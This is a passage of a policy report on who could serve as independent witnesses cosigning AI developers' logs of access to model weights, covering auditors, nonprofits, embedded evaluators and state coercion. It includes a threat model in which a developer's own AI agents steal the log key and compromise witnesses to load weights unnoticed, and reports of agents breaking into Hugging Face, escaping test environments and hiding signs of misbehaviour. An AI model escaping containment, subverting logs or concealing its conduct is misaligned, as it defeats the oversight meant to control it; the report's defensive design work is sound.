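A developer's own agents might attack the witnesses. They already work inside its network, and an agent that wanted to load the weights unnoticed would have a reason to steal the log's key and then compromise the witnesses. Hundreds of agents could attack all five servers at once. The 0.12% figure would then mean little, because it assumes that witnesses fail independently. One bug could also compromise all five witnesses if they ran the same software, so rivals on a panel should use different programs. They should also keep their keys in devices that refuse to sign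 a contradictory checkpoint even when an intruder controls the server.

In response to the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to include rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors was still revising it in November, according to Kasanmascheff. Until a law does so, the witness agreement has to set these rules. It could require a rival to report any escape to the overseers within a day, replace its witness key, and give up its seat until an inspector has examined the server.

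Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI more than once. Fortune reported that in September its agents escaped a secure test environment again and the company paused training for a second time. A panel that includes a rival therefore needs a spare witness that can take the rival's place at short notice.

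## Auditors as witnesses

An auditor is a firm that gives a professional opinion on a company's accounts, security or conduct. Audit firms don't sell AI models, so they have little use for a developer's launch plans, and people already trust them to vouch for other companies' records. But they usually do so only once a year, and the company whose records they check pays them.

### A yearly opinion and a cosignature

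An auditor's staff form an opinion by reading documents, interviewing employees and testing a sample of the company's controls. Their report covers a period that has already ended. A witness's software checks every checkpoint as it arrives and does not assess anything else.

If an intruder copies the weights in March and the auditor visits the following January, then without witnesses, whoever holds the log's key has had ten months to rebuild the log. But the auditor might find a forgotten copy of the weights that no witness could notice because its server records nothing.

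Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend checking things more often the faster they change. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more auditing. They would have auditors review governance and security practices once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-changing systems to continuous automated monitoring. On that principle, the rules about who may open an account need a yearly review, but the access log needs a check every few seconds or minutes.

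A yearly auditor can still do part of a witness's job with very little work. At each visit it keeps a copy of the latest signed checkpoint, and a year later it asks for a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the current one. A log padded to 10,000 entries an hour holds about 175 million entries after two years, yet the proof needs at most 29 hashes. The developer can then rewrite only what it has logged since the last visit. That leaves up to a year of entries exposed, so the auditor's checkpoint can back up the witnesses' signatures but not replace them.

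It is hard for an auditor to detect a theft by reading the log's entries. At 400 real accesses an hour, the log gains 3.5 million real entries a year. If a thief left ten of them, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including even one. An auditor should therefore check the entries for exports, new backups and reads by individual people first.

Auditors may also have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a model. Two had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor with about a week could easily recompute the root of a year's log but could read only a small part of it.

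### What a firm would have to add

| Kind of firm | What it already has | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Many clients, and long practice with independence rules | Engineers on call, and a service that runs every hour of the year |
| Security firm | Engineers who know how attackers work, sometimes with a night shift | A wall between witnessing and its other work for the developer |
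| Specialist AI auditor | Knowledge of how developers store and use weights | Enough staff for a rota, and enough clients to survive losing one |

All three would also have to isolate their witness server and signing key, as a government institute would. This matters most for a security firm. If it also tests the developer's defences, it may hold passwords or reports useful to an attacker, who could steal them and the witness key in a single break-in.

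Staff numbers matter most for specialist AI safety evaluators, since ordinary security auditing is a much larger and more mature trade. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put Apollo Research, one of the better-known evaluators, at 15 to 20 employees, so the five-person rota described earlier would take up a quarter to a third of its staff.

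Cosigning requires no knowledge of AI, so a firm can hire engineers who have run other internet services. The shortage of AI auditors therefore need not limit the number of witnesses, though it does limit how well anyone can judge the entries.

A firm would also have to explain what its signature means. Customers who see a famous accounting firm's name beside a log may assume that the firm has approved the developer's security, when its software has only checked some hashes. The firm should explain this wherever it publishes its key. Its lawyers will also want to know whether outsiders who misunderstood the signature could sue, which a later section covers.

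The firm that audits a developer's access log should not also hold a counted seat on the log's witness panel, because it could end up investigating its own mistake, as a regulator with a seat could. The developer can use one firm to audit and another to cosign, and the audit firm can keep its yearly checkpoint as an extra safeguard.

### What the fee does to a firm

A simple model shows when a paid witness would report its client. Let s be the share of the firm's revenue that comes from the developer, and p the chance that a failed proof comes to light even if the firm says nothing. Assume that the firm cares only about money. If it reports, it loses the developer's business. If it keeps quiet and someone finds out, it loses all its business. Reporting then costs s, and silence costs p on average, so the firm reports when

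p > s

An accounting firm that earns 1% of its revenue from the developer reports even if there is only a 2% chance that its silence would be discovered. A specialist with four equally large clients has s = 25% and reports only if the chance of discovery is much higher. The real thresholds will differ, since a firm may survive a scandal or report on principle, but the model explains why auditing rules limit dependence on one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They add that AI auditors may find such limits hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

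All the work the firm does for the developer counts towards s. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more. Suppose a firm with $10 million in revenue charges a developer $100,000 a year for witnessing. An honest alarm puts 1% of the firm's revenue at risk, or 11% if it also sells the developer a $1 million audit.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

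*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996.

The old system already had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

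The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

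Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the 240 plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the auditors' pass rate was 29 percentage points higher than the colleges'. Under the new system this gap shrank by 23 points, so false passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid it, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the result.

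Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and appeared to come from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extreme readings in the comparison group inflated the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped them.

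Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. The reform did not end the cheating. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

The researchers made all four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. In the model above, random assignment and central payment reduce s because the plant can no longer fire its auditor. Repeat visits raise p. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

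### How much of this applies to a witness

A pollution auditor could write down any number, and nobody would know without a second visit. The most common fraud in Gujarat was to report a reading just under the limit. Cosigning has no equivalent, because a witness reports no measurement and cannot turn a failed proof into a valid one.

A careless witness can still sign without verifying the proof, much as the Gujarat auditors skipped their measurements. Its signature looks the same either way, so a firm could save money by running software that signs whatever arrives. Besides running the test log suggested earlier, overseers can check for this on the real log. They take the developer's next genuine checkpoint, alter one hash in its consistency proof, and have the developer send it to the witness before the real request. A witness that signs has skipped the check. The checkpoint itself is genuine,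 so the developer has signed nothing false and the test leaves no misleading evidence of tampering.

This test takes seconds, so overseers can repeat it every month, whereas the colleges had to send staff to a factory. But it only catches carelessness, because a firm that has secretly agreed to sign one false log will pass every test.

The fee matters most when a person has to make a decision. Suppose a developer tells its witness that a crash has corrupted the log and asks the firm to delete its stored checkpoint and start again. From a paying client, this sounds like a routine support request. If the firm agreed, the witness would accept the next checkpoint on trust, as a new witness does, and a rewritten log would get a valid signature. Only the overseers should be able to authorise such a reset, and the firm should publish the old checkpoint each time.

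The experiment applies more directly to an auditor that reads the entries. Reading them takes judgement, and an auditor that wants to keep a client can usually find an innocent explanation for an odd entry. For this work, overseers should copy the Gujarat system closely. They can assign the auditor, pay it from a fund and have a second firm review some of the same entries.

Random assignment will be harder for AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but there may be only a handful of qualified AI auditors. Still, even if overseers have only three firms to draw from, the developer can no longer hire the most lenient one or fire the others.

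### Rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors, some of which would be easier to apply to witnesses. One is a public register of financial ties. Lead auditors would own no direct shares in the developer, and others on the team would disclose theirs. The paper does not propose banning shares for everyone because many AI experts hold them, and a ban might leave too few auditors. A witness firm can hire engineers from outside AI, so it can ban such shares for anyone with access to its key.

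They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow task under someone else's lead. A witness firm should also replace its signing key if the engineer who looks after it leaves to join the developer, even if nothing suggests that the engineer kept a copy.

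Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and contracts would use standard terms so that developers couldn't seek out an auditor who would give a favourable opinion. The fee could not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider the fee rule insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

Someone also has to check the auditors. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine firms and withdraw their accreditation. Its board would include people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could appoint members so that no single government controlled it. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second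 auditor repeat it, which could take months. Checking a witness's work is much easier, because an inspector can compare its signed checkpoints, as overseers do to detect a split view.

An appendix to the paper lists four alternatives to having the developer pay, which are insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. It treats insurers and regulators most favourably, because auditors who answer to them have less reason to please the developer. But it does not recommend any model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

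An insurer might welcome a finding that lets it refuse a claim, and an auditor that depended on the insurer could favor such findings. A witness paid by the insurer could not slant its findings this way, because an accusation needs two conflicting checkpoints signed by the developer. It is therefore safer for insurers to pay witnesses than to pay auditors.

A levy would cost developers little. If five of them split the cost of a $1 million-a-year rota equally, each would pay $200,000, or 0.04% of a $500 million annual revenue.

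Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. For the second-highest grade, which they consider very difficult to reach today, they would require funding from outside the developer and several auditors working over years. They assume that at least one of those auditors is honest and competent. One honest auditor is enough if that auditor can raise the alarm alone, but a panel that requires four of five signatures needs at least three honest witnesses to rule out a split view.

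### Audits of certificate authorities

Certificate authorities undergo both yearly audits and public logging, and browser makers act on the results. Mozilla's Root Store Policy requires each authority to use an independent, qualified auditor. The audits must cover, without gaps, the whole period from the day the authority creates a key until Mozilla stops trusting it. Reports must name the lead auditor and give the team's qualifications.

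Under the policy, the authority still hires the auditor, but Mozilla may refuse audits from a firm even if it meets every formal qualification. If a particular audit falls short, Mozilla may make the authority pay for another one covering the same period, and may insist on a new auditor. An authority that hires a lenient firm therefore risks paying for two audits.

Overseers of an access log can have the same power if they control the list of witness keys that the key-release machine accepts. When they remove a firm from it, the developer has to find another witness or run with fewer spare signatures. Mozilla can use its veto freely because it doesn't depend on any one authority for its income. A regulator or an insurer would be in a similar position, but a board that answers to the developer's shareholders would find a veto harder to use.

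The rule against gaps is also worth copying. When a developer replaces a witness, the new witness should start from the last checkpoint the old one signed, so that nobody can rewrite the log between the two appointments.

Auditors of certificate authorities already put hashes in their reports. Mozilla requires the auditor's yearly report to list the hash of each key that an authority has created but not yet used. An AI auditor could similarly print the access log's latest size and root hash in its report. Anyone who kept the report could later check the log against it.

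From July 2027, Mozilla will also require detailed reports on what the auditors tested and found. These can stay confidential, but an authority must give Mozilla its latest report within 30 days if asked, and may not sign an auditor contract that prevents this.

### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act that month as the only American AI law with such a requirement. DLA Piper also noted that independent audits are under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill from two members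 of Congress.

The audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie any payment to the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same incentive as one in Gujarat. The law firm expects few candidates to qualify at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

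Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no duty to keep an access log, with or without witnesses. The Act could still apply to one indirectly, because it requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the cybersecurity of unreleased weights. If a developer promised in its framework to have outside witnesses cosign its access log, the yearly auditor would have to check whether it had kept the promise. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, so the developer would have a reason to keep the promise, but cautious lawyers would also have a reason to leave it out of the framework.

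The Act's reporting rule may miss some thefts of model weights. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, a developer must report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, as a critical safety incident, when it results in death or injury. If a theft has not yet harmed anyone, the developer might not have to report it under that heading, and outsiders would depend on the log and the yearly audit to learn of it.

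Outsiders might not learn much from the published audit. The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website and send a redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, whereas Mozilla can demand the confidential reports on certificate authorities.

Developers may also restrict what an auditor writes down, copies or takes away. These restrictions make sense for entries that name staff and machines, especially since evaluators who work for several AI companies may carry knowledge from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues warn. But they could also stop an auditor from taking away a checkpoint, so the contract should make an exception for the log's size and its 64-character root hash.

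## Nonprofits and universities as witnesses

Nonprofits have no shareholders, and some refuse money from AI developers, so they are less exposed than auditors to pressure from a paying client. The candidates are AI evaluators, universities, and nonprofits that already run part of the internet's security systems. The best known of the last group is the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which operates the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

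| Candidate | What it gains by serving | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator, such as METR or Redwood Research | Progress on its mission, and closer contact with the developer | Access to the developer's unreleased models |
| University | A working system for its researchers to study | Grants or computing credits from the developer |
| Internet security nonprofit | Reputation in a new field, using skills it already has | Staff time, and some safety if a dispute draws attacks on its main service |

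### Donations, free tokens and access

METR says it is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. Even so, METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The $1 million rota described earlier would cost about 1.4% of that sum each year.

METR accepts free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, and these can be worth a lot. In March 2026 a thief stole one of METR's keys for public models and ran up usage that METR (2026) valued at about $600,000, all from credits the developer had given it.

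In the earlier model of a paid witness, a firm reports its client when the chance of discovery, p, exceeds the client's share of its revenue, s. METR's s is zero if only cash counts, but METR needs access to models, and it has run pilot assessments with five developers. If access to each matters equally and METR would lose access to one by raising an alarm, s is 20%, which is above the usual caps on an auditor's dependence on one client. The real figure is probably lower, because a developer that threw METR out after an alarm would look guilty, and donors might reward METR for speaking up. Automatic publication of checkpoints removes most of the problem because it raises p to nearly 100%.

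Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work and is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside a developer should have no other significant business with it.

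Nonprofits that refuse developers' money may depend heavily on one donor instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 to Epoch, a research nonprofit, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Five of Coefficient's gifts to Epoch since March 2025 total about $34.6 million. If one foundation supported two witnesses on this scale, overseers should treat them as partly under common control. METR has a contract with the European AI Office and many donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute. If METR and the UK institute both sat on a panel, their votes would therefore be slightly less than fully independent.

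METR's published rule covers developers' employees. Overseers should also ask any nonprofit whether any of its donors have invested in a developer, or have left one and kept their shares.

### Friends and former colleagues

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some developers' staff. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

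This objection is stronger against an evaluator's report than against a cosignature, because friendship can sway the judgement in a report but cannot make a failed proof valid. It still applies to the few decisions a witness's staff make, such as whether to reset a stored checkpoint when a friend at the developer says the log has crashed. The shared office is a more practical worry. If the developer's employees can walk past the device that holds the signing key, the device should be in a locked rack somewhere else.

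METR and Redwood Research also work together closely. They investigated the Hugging Face attack together, and one employee from each spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR published the results in October. Giving both a counted seat would add less protection than giving the seats to two nonprofits that rarely work together.

### What the night shift is for

A witness spends almost nothing on checking proofs and most of its budget on keeping the server running and the key safe.

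Uptime is the easier requirement to meet. Suppose a university's engineers work from nine to five on weekdays and nobody is on call at other times. If the witness server fails at a random moment, they start repairing it about 15 hours later on average. With two failures a year and two hours for each repair, the server is down for about 34 hours a year. Its uptime is then 99.6%, better than the 99% assumed in the earlier quorum figures.

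A failure at five on a Friday would last 64 hours, until nine on Monday. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the developer would then need all four other witnesses and would lack a quorum for about two and a half of those hours. One such weekend would also break Chrome's monthly uptime rule for mirrors. Overseers who want small organisations on the panel should set a yearly uptime target and appoint a spare witness.

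Break-ins are harder to handle without overnight staff. The thief who took METR's key in March used it for three weeks before METR noticed. METR's researchers were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and nobody received a bill because the tokens were free. A stolen witness key would be even harder to notice, since signing costs nothing.

If the key cannot leave the signing device, overseers can detect such a theft by having the device count its signatures. With a checkpoint every ten seconds, a witness signs 8,640 times a day. If it publishes each signature and the device's count for the day is 8,641, someone has used the key to sign something else. An intruder who controls the server can stop it from publishing signatures but cannot lower the count.

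METR's other arrangements suit a research group better than a signing service. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes an automated system that escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. A witness would sign 4,320 checkpoints in that time. After the year's incidents, METR hired a security lead, and in July it was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer.

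When hackers targeted METR in May, it turned off nearly all its public services while it worked out how far the attack had gone. That was sensible, but a witness running on those systems would have stopped signing. METR now keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems, and a witness server would need to be separate from both.

Small witnesses do not each need a night shift if the developer's overseers have one. If a witness key is stolen, the urgent step is to remove it from the overseers' list of accepted keys. One overseer rota can watch the signature counts of all five witnesses at a fifth of the cost of five rotas. This arrangement does not let the overseers sign for any witness.

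### Organisations that do not evaluate AI

ISRG already has much of what METR would have to build. Its certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, issues certificates at all hours, and if it joins Chrome's trial, it will have to run a mirror that meets Chrome's uptime rules anyway. ISRG doesn't need access to AI models, so most developers could do little to pressure it.

Google is an exception, because it develops frontier models and its browser could stop trusting the certificates ISRG issues through Let's Encrypt. ISRG would therefore be a weak witness for Google's access log, even if nobody at Google mentioned that power. ISRG also relies on sponsors and grants, so overseers should check whether a developer is one of its sponsors.

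Universities last longer than most companies, and a professor can usually publish an awkward finding without asking a manager. But research projects end when their grants do. A doctoral student might set up the witness, graduate two years later and leave nobody who knows how it works. The agreement should therefore be with the university's central computing department, which already maintains services for decades. Overseers should also ask whether the professor in charge advises a developer or receives research funding from one.

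A university could do useful work without serving as a witness. Its computing department could check on the witnesses by running the altered-proof test and comparing signed checkpoints, much as the engineering colleges checked on Gujarat's auditors. It could do all of this during working hours.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had three researchers, two of them from METR, to make sense of a large set of OpenAI's internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They published in late August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

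The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

An access log would present a similar problem. Three people reading for six eight-hour days, at ten seconds an entry, would get through about 52,000 entries, which is about five and a half days of the log at 400 accesses an hour. A nonprofit that monitored the log all year would have to use AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents would probably run on a frontier developer's model. If the suspected thief is one of the developer's own agents, a copy of the same model might be reading the evidence. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour.

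A monitor that reads entries also needs people inside the company who will explain them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees might hesitate to answer a monitor's questions after that. A witness doesn't have this problem, because it can do its whole job without speaking to anyone.

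Lawsuits are another burden on a monitor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. In American civil cases, lawyers for either side can subpoena outsiders for documents and testimony. A plain witness could hand over a list of sizes, times and hashes in an afternoon. A monitor might have to search a year of notes and argue in court over employees' names, which could cost a small nonprofit more than running a witness server.

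METR has put more thought into secrecy than most small organisations would. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, uses animal codenames for unreleased models and trains new staff with mock questioning. But in 2026 it found that a bug in a public web page had exposed some sensitive model data, which had ended up in a database that was supposed to hold none. METR believes no attacker reached the data. The same mistake with a log's entries could reveal which accounts can decrypt the weights.

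Some of the practices that help METR keep secrets would interfere with witnessing. Its staff may not comment on a developer based on non-public information, which would include a failed proof. METR also showed its account of the break-ins to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes at their request. A witness needs a written exception that lets it publish conflicting checkpoints, and it should give any advance notice to the overseers.

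Evaluators are more useful looking for ways around the log. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test at OpenAI also found some. In the same amount of time, a tester could look for a way to read the weights without leaving an entry in the log.

### Evaluators inside the developers

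On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams by October 15. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

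OpenAI named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
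- Transluce starts a six-week pilot in early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says that this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, on terms that OpenAI concedes are less expansive than METR had proposed.
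- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms mention a log of access to the weights. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but the assessments concern how models behave. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to cover an access log, if Anthropic keeps one, but neither METR nor Anthropic has said so.

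An embedded evaluator could not replace an outside witness, because it works on the developer's premises and hardware and the developer can end the arrangement. It can, however, check whether accesses are being logged, which a witness cannot. The evaluator picks a moment, watches a server load the weights, and later asks the developer to open the matching log entry and prove that it is in a checkpoint the witnesses cosigned. If 5% of ordinary accesses were unlogged, 60 such tests would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would not catch an insider who uses a hidden route to the weights only once.

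The organisation that runs these tests should preferably not hold a counted seat on the same panel. If METR raised an alarm about Anthropic's log, it could lose its work at Anthropic, which now involves six people. ISRG or a university would have nothing comparable to lose.

Developers' lawyers may want to reuse the assessors' contracts for witnesses, but two of the clauses would do serious harm. OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. For a witness, that evidence would be the two conflicting checkpoints. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar clause could stop a witness from disclosing a rewritten log for an unreleased model, whose weights a thief might want most.

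## Secret orders, seizure and hidden ownership

A government can influence a witness panel without having a seat on it. It can order a private witness to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone, send police to take the witness's server, or secretly own the company that runs the witness. A nonprofit may have to obey a court order even if no developer could buy it.

### What a state could demand

A state could make five demands of a witness. The table gives the number of witnesses that must obey before each one does harm.

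| Demand | 4-of-5 rule | 5-of-7 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a false view | Three for a split view, four to erase an entry that all five cosigned | Three for a split view, five to erase an entry that all seven cosigned |
| Surrender the signing key | The same numbers | The same numbers |
| Stop signing | Two to block a fail-closed log | Three |
| Stay silent about a failed proof | Every witness that received it | Every witness that received it |
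| Hand over metadata | One | One |

To use false cosignatures, the state also needs checkpoints signed with the log's own key, so it must compel the developer too, or steal the key.

Surrendering the key does more lasting damage than signing one false checkpoint, because the state can use the key again without asking. If a witness signs for five developers with a single key, the state can forge its cosignature on all five logs. A witness should therefore use a separate key for each log.

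Most of these demands are useful to the state only while they remain secret, and each extra order makes secrecy harder to keep. Suppose each organisation that receives an order has a 10% chance of letting it leak within a year. The chance of a leak is then 19% if the state needs the developer and one witness, and 34% if it needs the developer and three witnesses. Syta and colleagues designed witness cosigning so that an attacker must either control enough witnesses or show the false statement to an honest one and risk exposure. They pointed out that in the certificate system of 2015, a state could deceive a browser by coercing signatures from one certificate authority and two log servers.

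Adding witnesses does not protect against government demands for metadata, because a government needs only one witness to comply. Each new country on the panel gives another government a chance to obtain it. Padding the log limits what any of these governments would learn.

### The laws in four countries

| Law | What the state can demand | Secrecy | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letters | Subscriber and billing records from communications companies, without a judge's approval | The FBI can add a gag order, which the recipient can challenge in court | In force, with no expiry date |
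| US FISA section 702 | Foreigners' communications, from companies that carry or store them | The company must protect the secrecy of the collection | Expired in June, but existing orders continue |
| UK technical capability notices | That a telecoms operator keep the ability to carry out warrants, including by removing its own encryption | The operator may not reveal the notice without permission | In force, amended in 2024 |
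| Australia's assistance regime | Technical help from many kinds of communications and software company, and in some cases new tools | Revealing a notice can bring five years in prison | In force since 2018 |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Support, assistance and cooperation from any organisation or citizen | Everyone must protect the intelligence secrets they know | In force since 2017 |

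The FBI would learn little by sending a national security letter to a witness, which has no subscribers in the usual sense. But it could send one to the witness's hosting company and learn who rents the server.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act reaches further, but its future is uncertain. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, under a programme that a court approves once a year. When the law was about to lapse in June, McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies would still have to comply until the court's latest approval ran out. That will happen on March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate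 voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Senator Mark Warner wants to attach a renewal to a larger bill before the end of the year. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose that plan, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

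An American developer is not a lawful target under section 702, because it is not a foreigner abroad. A Swiss nonprofit that witnesses the developer's log could be a target, if an agency thought its messages had intelligence value. If the nonprofit rents its server from an American cloud company, the agency can order that company to hand over the data it stores for the nonprofit. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must comply with such orders. A developer that appoints a foreign witness to get beyond the American government's reach should make sure the witness's server, email and backups are beyond that reach too.

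The British and Australian laws could cover a witness if its server counts as a communications service. Their definitions are broad enough to make that arguable, but the legislators were thinking of phone companies and messaging apps.

### Whether a state can compel a false signature

None of these laws mentions cosignatures, and as far as public records show, no court has decided whether a state can compel a false one.

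An American witness would have a good argument against an order to sign a false view of the log. A cosignature is a statement that the witness has seen a consistent log, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things. The closest case came in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the order compelled speech. The Justice Department withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the objection. The witness would have a stronger complaint than Apple had, because it would be signing a false statement, while Apple would have been signing software it had made.

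The American surveillance laws don't fit a demand for a false cosignature well either, because a national security letter covers records and section 702 covers help with collecting communications. The government might instead ask a court for a special order, as it did with Apple, and the first hearing could take place without the witness.

Australia's law has the clearest wording for a witness to rely on. Agencies can request help concealing a covert operation, but under the law this help does not include making a false or misleading statement. A witness could argue that a false cosignature is such a statement, though the exception applies only to requests for help with concealment. British law has no equivalent wording about false statements by an operator. China's duty to cooperate is so general that a witness would have little basis for an argument.

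A state can compel silence much more easily, since every law in the table already provides for it. So a developer's overseers should expect that a coerced witness will not be able to tell them about the coercion.

### A key, a notice and a front company

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one of its users. When the two sides could not agree on how to collect it, a court ordered Levison to hand over the private keys that protected the traffic of all of his roughly 400,000 customers. He first supplied them on paper, in type too small to read easily, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He did so after two days, then closed the service that August, and a gag order kept him from explaining why. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in 2014 because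 he had not raised his main objections in time, so it did not decide whether the demand for the keys was lawful.

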